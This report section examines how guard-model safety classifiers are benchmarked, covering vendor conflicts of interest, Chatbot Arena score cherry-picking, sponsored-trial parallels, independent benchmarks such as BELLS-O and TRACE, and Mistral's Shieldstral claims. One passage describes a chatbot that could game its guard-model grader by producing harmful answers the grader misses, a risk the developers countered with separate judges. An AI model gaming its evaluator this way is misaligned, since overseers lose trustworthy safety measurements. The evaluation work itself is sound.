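On Chatbot Arena, a user writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings. Singh and colleagues studied 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions at once and published a score only for the version they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and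 March 2025.

The researchers simulated the benefit of picking the best of several versions, but the paper reports inconsistent gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the simulated gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen themselves. Arena estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink as new votes came in after release.

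Singh and colleagues ran a small experiment on the real site, so its results don't depend on imaginary versions. They entered the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. That is true, and the same noise is why picking the higher score is biased. If the margins, about 21 points either way, are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average (calculated for this report). Arena's estimate of 11 points implies margins about half as wide, which more votes would produce. The two sides therefore disagree less about how picking the best score creates bias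 than about how many votes the models get before someone picks a winner.

Arena also argued that helping companies find their best model is good. But the published score still needs to come from data that wasn't used to choose the model. For developers that had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model received 2,000 new votes after release. The software developer Simon Willison criticised an earlier reply from Arena for not addressing the cherry-picking of scores.

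Both sides had interests to protect. Arena was defending its own site, and most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and had complained that its models got too few votes. The paper discloses this at some length.

For guard models, the problem is probably worse in one respect. New votes gradually correct an inflated Arena score, but ToxicChat's prompts don't change, so a score inflated by luck stays inflated. A vendor can also test 27 versions on ToxicChat without anyone's permission, and no outsider could count them the way Singh and colleagues counted Meta's.

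### Sponsored drug trials

Medicine has much more evidence on sponsored comparisons. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) collected trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. They took 30 abstracts of company-funded trials and replaced the drug names with "Drug A" and "Drug B". Two doctors who didn't know who the sponsors were then rated which drug each abstract favoured. They picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 abstracts and agreed with each other on all 30.

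The researchers also looked at 21 reports on five pairs of drugs, grouped by which manufacturer had paid. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in all but three reports, and some pairs had opposite winners under different sponsors. Companies paying for trials of good drugs could explain a high success rate, but it wouldn't explain these reversals, because two drugs can't each be better than the other.

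Heres and colleagues then looked for choices in the trials that might explain this. The last column of the table gives a rough counterpart for guard models.

| Choice in some drug trials | Likely effect | Guard-model counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing up to 12 mg of risperidone a day, when evidence favoured 4–8 mg | More side effects, no extra benefit | Running the rival in a mode that is too strict for the test set |
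| Capping olanzapine at 15 mg a day | Rules out the most effective dose, 20 mg | Switching off a rival's reasoning |
| Not saying whether patients had already failed to respond to the older drug | The older drug may look weaker | Testing on prompts chosen because older guard models missed them |
| Putting unfavourable results in a short sentence at the end, or leaving them out | Readers miss them | Leaving a lost test set out of the main table |

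The researchers could not prove that these choices changed any result. They described most of the problems as subtle and saw no deliberate attempt to mislead.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) used a stronger design. It compared trials of the same combinations of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors, so a real difference between the drugs can't explain the result. A drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer had sponsored the trial, according to Drug Discovery News. The visible features of the trials didn't explain this effect, but unpublished results explained an important part of it.

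Reviews across medicine have found the same pattern, but with a smaller effect. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) covers 75 papers on drug and device studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to have results that favoured the sponsor's product, and standard checks for bias couldn't explain the difference. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often.

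Some evidence is weaker or points the other way. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92.1% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor, compared with 80.1% of those with mixed funding. But heavily cited trials are likely to be trials of successful drugs. *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs in schizophrenia biased?* found that neither blinded nor open trials favoured the sponsored drug on average when the outcome was patients stopping treatment for any reason. Stopping treatment is easy to count, which may leave less room for bias than a symptom scale does.

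The same mechanisms can apply to guard models, though the 49% figure can't be carried over to them. A drug trial takes months or years, but at the speed Liu and colleagues measured, Qwen3Guard-8B would get through the 1,725 prompts of WildGuardTest in under two minutes. A vendor can therefore easily run many tests and publish a few, and anyone else can easily repeat the published ones.

Only one pair of models in the guard-model papers comes close to allowing Oostrom's comparison. When YuFeng-XGuard-8B's developers tested it on prompts, it beat Qwen3Guard-8B in loose mode, but it lost in tests by Liu and colleagues, who made neither model. This looks like a sponsor effect, but the two evaluations used different test sets and averages, which could also explain the reversal.

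### Why vendors should still run comparisons

If vendors stopped testing rivals, many comparisons would not exist. Heres and colleagues found that drug companies' trials often had better methods than independent ones, including central randomisation and regular audits. The independent trials were often too small, with nine to 113 patients per group. The researchers also doubted that public money would cover every question worth studying. It probably won't cover every comparison of guard models either, since few outsiders have a reason to pay for human labels in a dozen languages.

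Developers also understand their own model best. They know which template it needs and which inputs break it, and an outside tester may not. A vendor's test is therefore weakest in its results for the rival's model. When that rival is Qwen3Guard, anyone can rerun its side of the test because the weights are public. To check the whole comparison, outsiders also need the vendor's new model or its answers.

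A company can also reduce its own conflict of interest. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how Qwen's developers trained a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B, using Qwen3Guard's verdicts as feedback. If Qwen3Guard had also graded the result, the chatbot could have scored well by producing harmful answers of a kind that Qwen3Guard misses. The developers therefore used two other judges, WildGuard and the general-purpose model Qwen3-235B, to grade the chatbot's answers to 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones.

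When the feedback rewarded only safety, the chatbot refused 96.6% of requests with "thinking" switched off. When the feedback also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the share of answers WildGuard rated safe rose from 64.7% to 98.1%, and the share Qwen3-235B rated safe rose from 47.5% to 86.5%. WildGuard therefore still rated about 2% of the answers unsafe, while Qwen3-235B rated more than 13% unsafe.

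The second judge isn't fully independent, because it is also a Qwen model and a version of it helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. Even so, it gave harsher ratings than WildGuard. The report's summary includes only WildGuard's more favorable figures, but the table has both sets, so readers can see how much the result depends on the judge.

### Rules from antivirus testing

Antivirus testing has a similar conflict of interest and a written procedure for handling it. Antivirus products also classify items as harmful or harmless, and their makers also care about rankings. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, sets rules for testers and vendors in its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019).

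Under these rules, the tester must give at least five business days' notice to every vendor whose products may be in the test. The test plan must describe the product versions, settings, scoring and source of the samples. The tester can refuse a vendor's request to be left out, so a vendor can't avoid a bad result just by asking.

A vendor that makes certain disclosures about its product may, at no extra charge, check how the tester configured the product and publish a comment on the results on AMTSO's website. The tester may reply to the comment once. The final report must disclose who funded the test, any material conflicts of interest and what other services the tester sells.

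Two further AMTSO rules would suit guard models. If a product behaves very strangely, for example if its detection rate drops from 90% to zero between one month and the next, the tester has to try to contact the vendor before calling the product defective. Under a similar rule for guard models, Young would have tried to contact Meta about the 21.8% detection rate in Young's results for Llama Guard 3 8B. The other rule covers "golden samples", which are versions that are built to do well in tests and never reach ordinary customers. Vendors have to disclose any important difference between the tested product and the one they sell. A guard-model vendor that publishes scores for an internal version should do the same.

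AMTSO confirms that a test followed the rules, not that its results are accurate. Vendors also had a large part in writing those rules. Of the 15 people listed in the working group for the 2019 standard, ten came from companies that make security products and two came from testing labs. Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, describes criticism of the number of vendors among AMTSO's members. It also mentions an antitrust suit by the testing company NSS Labs against AMTSO and three vendors, which was dismissed.

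### What a guard-model vendor can do

Heres and colleagues suggested asking the maker of a competing drug which dose to use. A guard-model vendor could likewise tell Alibaba which Qwen3Guard version, mode and template it plans to use, and send the list of test items, a week or two before the final run. It could then publish any reply next to the results. If Alibaba doesn't answer, the vendor can say so in one sentence in the paper.

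The dispute over Chatbot Arena shows that a reply from the party being criticized can improve a paper. Arena complained that Singh and colleagues had left out the margins of error for their identical copies of a model, and the paper now includes them.

A vendor should disclose more than the authors' employers, which readers can usually see anyway. It should also say whether any author helped make one of the test sets, and how many versions of the new model the team scored on those sets before choosing one. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Nobody can enforce such a limit on tests a company runs on its own computers, but the vendor can still report how many versions it tested.

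Releasing the code and every model's answer to every test item is more useful than only disclosing the conflict of interest. Sceptics can use the answers to rescore Qwen3Guard in strict or loose mode, look for parsing errors and run a paired test without a GPU, even if the new model is closed. If some test items are too dangerous to publish, the vendor can release their ID numbers, labels and the models' answers.

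Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before seeing the results. For a guard model, the plan would name the baselines, versions, modes, test sets and main score. Oostrom found that preregistration may reduce the sponsor effect in drug trials. But in the study of heavily cited trials, results favoured the sponsor about as often in trials with a publicly available protocol (89.7%) as in those without one (84.0%).

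Preregistration is also easier to get around with public test sets, because a guard-model vendor can run every public test in an afternoon and write the plan after seeing the results. Running a drug trial in secret and then registering it as new is harder. A preregistered plan is convincing only if the vendor couldn't have seen the test items, for example because they are new or an independent body holds them. For public sets, released answers and a reply from the rival are worth more than a preregistered plan.

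### Legal limits on comparative claims

The EU's 2006 directive on misleading and comparative advertising lets companies name competitors in their advertising only if the comparison is not misleading and objectively compares features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative. Courts and authorities can require advertisers to provide evidence for their factual claims. A lead over a rival's model would be hard to verify if it depends on a secret test set, and might not be representative if it comes from a single unusual one. The directive covers a technical report only if the report serves to promote a product. A sales page that quotes the same score is more clearly covered.

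In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's account of the complaint, Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose text. The FTC alleged that the model was trained to classify only academic writing, although Workado marketed it for much wider use.

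The final order, dated August 28, 2025, forbids Workado to make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. The company must keep that evidence and file compliance reports every year from 2026 to 2029.

The order binds only Workado, and the case concerned a claim about its own product, not a comparison with a rival. But a guard-model vendor could make much the same mistake by testing on English chatbot prompts and advertising the score as general accuracy. It is less clear how much evidence would be enough. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that standards for AI performance claims were still developing and would probably require information about both testing and training.

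## Independent benchmarks and shared test sets

A vendor that evaluates its own model chooses the tests, even if it discloses everything and invites its rivals to reply. With an independent benchmark, someone else chooses them.

An independent benchmark must be run by people who have no guard model of their own and who disclose who paid for the work. They must run all the models in the same test setup, using the input format that each developer recommends. The developers must not have seen the test items.

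The last condition is the hardest to meet. Qwen3Guard came out in September 2025, so prompts written in 2026 are new to it. But many benchmarks from 2026 reuse some prompts from older public sets. A published set also stops being new once developers of later guard models can download it.

### GuardBench, AILuminate and the first BELLS

In 2024, Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez published GuardBench, which combines 40 safety datasets into one benchmark for guard models. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) call it the closest open counterpart to their own benchmark, but note that it predates current models and reports neither cost nor speed. A collection like this gives every tester the same items, but few of the items are new to developers because the datasets already existed.

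AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots rather than ranking guard models. It is relevant here mainly for MLCommons' list of hazard categories. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues note in *SalamahBench* (2026) that the developers of Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard adopted this list.

*BELLS* (2024) proposed three groups of tests for guard models, covering known failures, emerging failures and the failures of future systems such as AI agents. A later evaluation in the same series found that simply asking a general-purpose model whether a message was harmful worked better than using a commercial guard product.

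*SoK* (2025) surveyed defences against jailbreaks and ranked them by the average of five measures, including detection, false alarms, delay and memory use. Meta's Prompt-Guard came first, although its detection was fairly weak. The ranking predates Qwen3Guard.

### BELLS-O

BELLS-O, the 2026 successor to BELLS, comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Its authors work at Graz University of Technology, the SPAR research programme and the French AI safety centre CeSIA. The UK AI Security Institute gave them a grant, and they declare no competing interests. They tested 33 systems from 17 developers, running each guard model in its own input format.

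The prompt test has 1,100 harmful prompts in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. In most categories, the researchers wrote 30 harmful prompts themselves, took 40 from public sets such as HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, and generated 30 with a language model. Two authors approved every prompt, and they left out borderline cases. The response test has 1,300 generated answers. The researchers ran both tests five times.

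The table gives the percentage of unsafe prompts and responses that each system caught, with separate results for prompts the researchers wrote and prompts from public sets.

| System | All unsafe prompts | Researchers' own | From public sets | Unsafe responses | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 94.9 | 91.0 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5 | 88.9 | 98.0 | 94.6 | 0.72 |
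| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 93.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 91.3 | 0.19 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92.9 | 84.8 | 98.6 | 94.3 | 0.17 |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9 | 89.7 | 92.3 | 96.1 | 0.43 |
| WildGuard-7B | 92.5 | 85.0 | 96.7 | 91.3 | 0.17 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 89.0 | 81.7 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70.4 | 52.0 | 80.6 | 82.3 | 0.29 |

Qwen3Guard-8B caught more unsafe prompts than any of the other 23 systems in that test and flagged none of the harmless ones. It led PolyGuard and Ministral 3B, a small general-purpose model, by the same margin, but only the lead over PolyGuard is statistically significant. Qwen3Guard's results presumably differ from PolyGuard's on fewer prompts than from Ministral's, which makes the same gap less likely to be due to chance.

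The results for the researchers' own prompts are more informative than the total. PolyGuard slightly outperforms Qwen3Guard-8B on prompts from public sets, but Qwen3Guard-8B leads by six points on the new ones, where it has the highest score of all 24 systems. This is good evidence that leaked test items aren't the main reason for Qwen3Guard's detection rate. All 24 systems, including general-purpose models, did worse on the new prompts, so those prompts are probably harder. Their harmful purpose is also explicit, which isn't true of most of the new prompts in Young's study. Qwen3Guard-8B caught only about a third of Young's new prompts.

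Qwen3Guard's first place also depends on strict mode. In loose mode, the 8B model would catch 82.3% of the unsafe prompts and fall to 17th of 24. The 12.6-point gap means it labelled about 139 prompts "controversial" that BELLS-O classes as clearly harmful.

Strict mode raised no false alarms in this test because all the harmless prompts are clearly harmless. In *PGuard*'s tests on real conversations, it flagged 13.0% of prompts. Waibl and colleagues point out that even for clearly harmless prompts, zero false alarms in 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%.

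The response test is weaker evidence. Every harmful prompt in it has a harmful answer and every harmless prompt has a harmless one, so a guard model could do well by classifying only the prompt. The test contains no refusals of harmful requests, which a response classifier has to label as safe.

The researchers also found a source of bias in their synthetic unsafe prompts, which an uncensored Mistral model had written. In the first run, Ministral 3B caught about 97% of all the unsafe prompts, far more than any other system. After the team had other models paraphrase the 380 synthetic ones, Ministral's score fell to about 94%, while no other score changed materially. Since the other prompts stayed the same, its detection rate on the paraphrased ones must have fallen by roughly nine points (calculated here). Testers should therefore avoid generating test items with a model related to one they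 are testing.

Using one setup for every model also has a drawback. BELLS-O gave all the general-purpose models the same short question, but in a preliminary test, a longer prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% and lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. The finding that the best guard models match the best general-purpose models therefore depends partly on the prompt. BELLS-O also leaves unparseable answers out of its scores. This doesn't affect Qwen3Guard, which labelled every prompt, but gpt-oss-20b gave no usable label for about a fifth of them.

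BELLS-O has separate tests for jailbreaks and prompt injections, but it evaluated Qwen3Guard only on content moderation. Its jailbreak tests covered five dedicated attack detectors as well as general-purpose models. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Qwen3Guard has a jailbreak category, so its results on those tests would have been useful.

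### TRACE

TRACE, published in August 2026, tests guard models on prompts, the reasoning a model writes before answering, and final responses. Six of its 11 authors work at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia and five at the oil company Aramco. Neither institution has a guard model in the test. The university funded the work, and Google contributed a gift. Google's ShieldGemma models are among the 18 tested and did badly.

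In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took unsafe prompts from S-Eval and safe ones from WildChat. Two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, answered all 1,993 prompts, as did altered versions of both that no longer refuse requests. The researchers dropped incomplete outputs and kept 5,000 of a possible 7,972. Three larger models labelled each part of the conversation by majority vote.

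The table gives F1 scores. The last row, calculated here, shows the approximate score for flagging everything.

| Guard model | Prompts | Reasoning | Final responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-0.6B | 88.2 | 76.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 85.5 | 71.8 | 81.5 |
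| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| Flagging everything | 73 | 63 | 62 |

YuFeng-XGuard-8B and Qwen3Guard-8B share a base model, Qwen3-8B. YuFeng-XGuard leads by 8.5 points on reasoning and 2.5 on final responses, and the two are almost level on prompts. These results partly support the developers' own ranking in *YuFeng-XGuard*, which reports a lead on both prompts and responses.

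The lead on reasoning is too large to be due to chance. The lead on final responses is less certain because several responses share a prompt. If there were 1,993 separate items and the two classifiers disagreed on 10% of them, a paired test at the 5% significance level would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of about 2.0 percentage points.

However, TRACE fails the fourth condition for YuFeng-XGuard, because that model's training data included S-Eval data and possibly some of the prompts used in TRACE. TRACE's reasoning and responses are new, but its labels follow S-Eval's risk categories, which are also YuFeng-XGuard's default policy. One of those categories, reckless advice on finance, medicine or law, has no counterpart among Qwen3Guard's nine.

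YuFeng-XGuard has no lead on the prompts, where familiarity with them should help it most, so that familiarity doesn't explain the results well on its own. Familiarity with the rules is harder to dismiss. On Think, a set of reasoning text labelled by Qwen's developers, Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode beats YuFeng-XGuard-8B 84.2 to 82.9 in the YuFeng team's own tests. The order of the two 8B models is reversed on reasoning text in a test that uses S-Eval's categories.

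Wu and colleagues don't say in their setup description how they counted "controversial" labels. Their prompt score suggests they used strict mode, because in the YuFeng team's tests Qwen3Guard-8B scored 86.6 on S-Eval prompts in strict mode and 72.7 in loose mode.

TRACE also helps with the earlier question of whether Qwen3Guard judges reasoning well only when it comes from models like those in its training data. Qwen3Guard's F1 on reasoning was 75.6 for text from the Qwen models and 76.1 for text from the Gemma models, so these results show no sign of that limitation.

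The labels look unreliable for one type of attack, in which a cipher or another encoding hides the harmful request. Both sizes of ShieldGemma score identically on these prompts in every column of the results, matching a program that flags everything. Their F1 of 47.3 implies that only 31% of the encoded prompts are labelled "unsafe" (calculated for this report), although S-Eval built them from risky requests. The labelling models probably failed to decode many of them. Wu and colleagues conclude that guard models are vulnerable to encoded attacks, which may well be true, but a guard model that decoded every prompt could still score poorly on these labels.

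Independent testers can also have trouble running a model. ShieldGemma's other results conflict so much that at least one team probably ran it incorrectly. In BELLS-O, the 2B version caught 18.3% of unsafe prompts and flagged no harmless ones. Wu and colleagues report the opposite pattern, with false-positive rates much higher than the share of unsafe items missed. Its F1 of 49.4 on TRACE prompts is compatible with that pattern only if it flagged a larger share of the safe prompts than of the unsafe ones, which is worse than guessing (also calculated here).

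### Tests in particular languages

Several 2026 benchmarks test Qwen3Guard in languages that the English sets don't cover, but most come from teams with their own guard model.

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws its safety rules from 17 regulatory documents in 13 jurisdictions. A language model extracted the rules from each document in its original language, and the team generated test items in that language rather than translating them. French and Canadian French are separate settings because they follow different rules. Five language models labelled each item, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. They also had a language model rewrite 1,000 unsafe responses as safe ones of the same length, tone and structure. This prevents a guard model from relying on style, which BELLS-O's response test does not do.

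The same team trained its own guard model, BabelGuard, on 31,000 more items made by the same process. The larger BabelGuard had the highest F1 on BabelSafe, ahead of 11 baselines that included Qwen3Guard. Its score reflects both the quality of the model and the advantage of training on data made the same way as the test set. Human annotators agreed with the labels only 81.6% of the time on average, so small differences between models mean little.

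*SEA-Guard* (2026) presents a guard model for Southeast Asian languages. It measures the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, so it doesn't need to choose between strict and loose mode. On its general safety tests, SEA-Guard-8B scores 95.7 on prompts and 92.4 on responses, compared with 94.7 and 93.1 for Qwen3Guard-8B. SEA-Guard's developers did not train it on general safety datasets, so these tests give it no obvious advantage.

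SalamahBench is closer to an outside test. Abdelnasser and colleagues, from an AI company in Cairo and universities in Saudi Arabia, the United States and Northern Ireland, built it to test Arabic chatbots. It has 8,270 harmful prompts, each in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties. To choose a judge for the chatbots' answers, they compared the judgments of Qwen3Guard-8B, Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard with human labels. This is a sensible way to choose a guard model for Arabic, because it tests each candidate on the kind of text it will have to judge.

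### Vendor rankings and outside rankings

Several guard models appear in both a vendor's tests and at least one outside benchmark. The table ranks five of them by average score, using the 8B versions of Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard. The ranking from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses Qwen3Guard's better mode for each test set, while the YuFeng-XGuard and BELLS-O rankings use its strict mode.

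| Test | Prompts, best first | Responses, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own | Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard, WildGuard | Qwen3Guard, WildGuard, PolyGuard |
| YuFeng team's own | YuFeng-XGuard, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, WildGuard | YuFeng-XGuard, Qwen3Guard, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, WildGuard, PolyGuard |
| BELLS-O | Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard, WildGuard, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard, WildGuard, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard |
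| TRACE | PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard, YuFeng-XGuard, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, WildGuard | YuFeng-XGuard, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, WildGuard |

Qwen3Guard outperforms WildGuard on both tasks in all four tests. The BELLS-O results also support Qwen's claim that Qwen3Guard outperforms PolyGuard, but on TRACE, PolyGuard leads by 2.7 points on prompts and half a point on final responses.

The YuFeng team's prompt ranking puts the four rival models in the table in the same order as TRACE's. The team's own model drops from first in its ranking to third in TRACE's, although it trails Qwen3Guard there by just 0.2 points. One would expect this if the team tested its rivals fairly but chose prompt sets that suited its own model.

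Only PolyGuard changes position on responses, moving from last to second. Its average in the YuFeng team's tests includes the unexplained XSTest score of 35.2. Without XSTest, PolyGuard would average 79.0, ahead of WildGuard's 74.1 (new calculations from the published scores).

The outside evidence favoring YuFeng-XGuard over Qwen3Guard therefore concerns responses and reasoning, not prompts. RealGuard's developers also tested both models and found that Qwen3Guard-8B in loose mode did better than YuFeng-XGuard on prompts and matched it on responses.

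### Public and private test sets

Publishing a test set lets outsiders check its labels, but it also lets developers train on it. As a compromise, BELLS-O's four datasets are on Hugging Face but require an access request. This limits casual access to harmful material and makes accidental contamination less likely, but it can't stop a developer with access from training on the data. SalamahBench is available only on request from its authors.

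MLCommons keeps AILuminate's official prompts hidden and publishes a separate practice set. To combine the advantages of public and private sets, a benchmark could keep its current items private, replace them every year, and then publish the old ones with every model's answers. Outsiders would find errors a year late, but no developer could train on the items in use.

A benchmark with new items can still be out of date if the models it tests are old. The newest general-purpose model in BELLS-O's moderation tests dates from February 2026, so the benchmark can't show whether guard models still match the best general-purpose ones. Its clear-cut prompts are also becoming too easy, as the top eight systems score within 2.5 points of one another.

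A shared test set also applies one policy to every model. Microsoft's moderation service caught 52.9% of BELLS-O's unsafe prompts overall. It caught about 90% of the prompts on hate speech, sexual content and self-harm, but 7% of those on hacking and 13% of those on privacy. The total is therefore of little use to a social network that wants to remove hate speech.

Whether a prompt is "unambiguously harmful" depends on who is judging it. One of BELLS-O's unsafe prompts asks how to avoid being recognised at a group sex event. A children's education service would want to block that question, but a dating service might not. Agreement among independent testers can't settle such a case, so an operator should look for scores on the categories that match its own rules.

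### Shared records of results

Collecting results in one place would help even when the tests differ. Waibl and colleagues released their testing code, which works with any dataset on Hugging Face, and an interactive leaderboard that shows detection, false alarms, delay and cost separately so operators can decide how to weigh them.

Hugging Face also lets developers show benchmark scores on a model's page. In its 2026 system, other users can submit scores too, and these are labeled "community". A "verified" mark requires a digital signature as proof that others can audit and repeat the run. For a guard model, verification would help rule out copying errors and undisclosed settings. It would not show that the training data was free of test items or that the test's policy suited the model, and anyone reporting a verified Qwen3Guard score would still need to state the mode.

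*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual guard model, takes its multilingual baseline scores from the PolyGuard paper and Qwen's report. It notes that the two sources agree to within 0.1 points where they overlap. This agreement helps confirm the scores only if Qwen's developers ran the models again instead of copying the earlier results. HaloGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard-8B on English responses is only 0.06 points, far too small to show that HaloGuard is better.

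In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, the developers tested 15 guard models in one benchmark run and put a warning symbol next to scores that leaked test data may have inflated, including two for Nvidia's Nemotron guard model. Shared leaderboards could do the same, so that readers see a score and the reason to doubt it together.

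## Judging a published claim: Mistral's Shieldstral

Shieldstral is a good release for trying out these checks because Mistral disclosed enough for outsiders to test most of its claims. The model has about 3 billion parameters. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, published on August 4, 2026, claims in its summary that the model outperforms models up to seven times its size. The subtitle makes the weaker claim that it matches such models on text.

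### What Mistral compared

Mistral tested Shieldstral on 16 benchmarks, 13 of text and three of images. Five of the text benchmarks cover both prompts and responses, which makes 18 text results. Mistral compared Shieldstral with ten baselines of 4 to 20 billion parameters. One of them, ShieldGemma 2, judges only images, so the text comparison has nine baselines.

Mistral used a threshold of 0.5 for Shieldstral and ShieldGemma, averaged Qwen3Guard-8B's results in strict and loose mode, and ran GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B at high reasoning effort. It turned off reasoning in Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5 guard model for the public benchmarks. Shieldstral's average F1 on text was 84.9, the same as GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B's.

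*Shieldstral*, the technical report, includes all of these settings, which is more than many vendors disclose. The weights are open under Apache 2.0. According to Mistral AI's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, there is no hosted version, so outsiders can test the same model that operators use. Mistral also published the results of its own adaptability test, in which Shieldstral scored 91.3, below GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B at 94.1.

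Mistral AI's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, gives the scores for individual test sets. It covers 15 of the 18 text results, omitting Aegis, SimpleSafetyTests and SafeRLHF. The averages below are new calculations from those scores.

| Tests | Shieldstral | GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | Qwen3Guard-8B, mean of modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts, 5 sets | 87.8 | 86.0 | 84.5 |
| English responses, 6 sets | 86.0 | 84.5 | 85.9 |
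| Multilingual, 4 tests | 81.7 | 85.4 | 80.9 |
| All 15 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 84.1 |

### The tie with GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B

Shieldstral wins seven of the 15 tests and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B wins eight, so "matches" is a fair description of the total. But the total combines a small lead in English with a larger deficit in other languages. On prompts in RTP-LX, Shieldstral scores 70.3 and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B scores 83.9. In Mistral's breakdown by language, Shieldstral's biggest problem is Indonesian, where it scores 55.5 on prompts and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B scores 78.5. Shieldstral is also weak in Arabic, which the model card lists as a supported language, though it doesn't list Indonesian.

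The tie also depends on which test sets are included. Shieldstral would lead by 1.2 points without the RTP-LX prompts and trail by 0.8 points without the two Aegis 2.0 tests.

The phrase "seven times its size" also needs explanation. Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026), a product documentation page, lists the model at 3.8 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B has 21 billion, about five and a half times as many, but uses only 3.6 billion of them for each token, which is close to Shieldstral's total.

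The AI company Reflection measured the difference in practice when it tested both models against its own (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, *Iris Content Guard*, 2026). At high reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B needed only about 1.5 times as much computation per item as Shieldstral, and at low effort it needed less. Shieldstral's real advantages are that it needs much less memory and answers in one token. At high effort, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B generated an average of 1,758 tokens per item, one after another, which is far too slow for many chatbots.

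Mistral doesn't publish the policy text it gave GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B for the public benchmarks, and that text affects the score a great deal. On the six English response sets, the model averages 84.5 in Mistral's tests and 74.0 in Reflection's, where it followed Reflection's policy. Mistral's policy evidently suited these sets reasonably well, but outsiders can't check whether a better one would have broken the tie.

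### The lead over Qwen3Guard

Mistral seems to have run Qwen3Guard correctly. On four of the five English prompt sets, its scores for Qwen3Guard-8B are within 0.4 points of the mean of the two modes' scores in Qwen's report. On WildGuardTest, Mistral's score for Qwen3Guard-8B is about a point higher than that mean, which favours Qwen3Guard.

The problem is that the comparison averages Qwen3Guard-8B's modes. Shieldstral's lead over Qwen3Guard-8B comes mostly from ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, where strict mode lowers Qwen3Guard-8B's average. The table compares other ways of scoring Qwen3Guard-8B. The first two rows come from Mistral's model card and the next two from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. The last row and all the averages are new calculations.

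| Model and setting | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 84.1 | 81.4 | 86.2 | 88.1 | 99.4 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, mean of modes | 75.6 | 74.7 | 84.6 | 88.2 | 99.3 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 68.9 | 68.8 | 86.1 | 88.9 | 100.0 | 82.5 |
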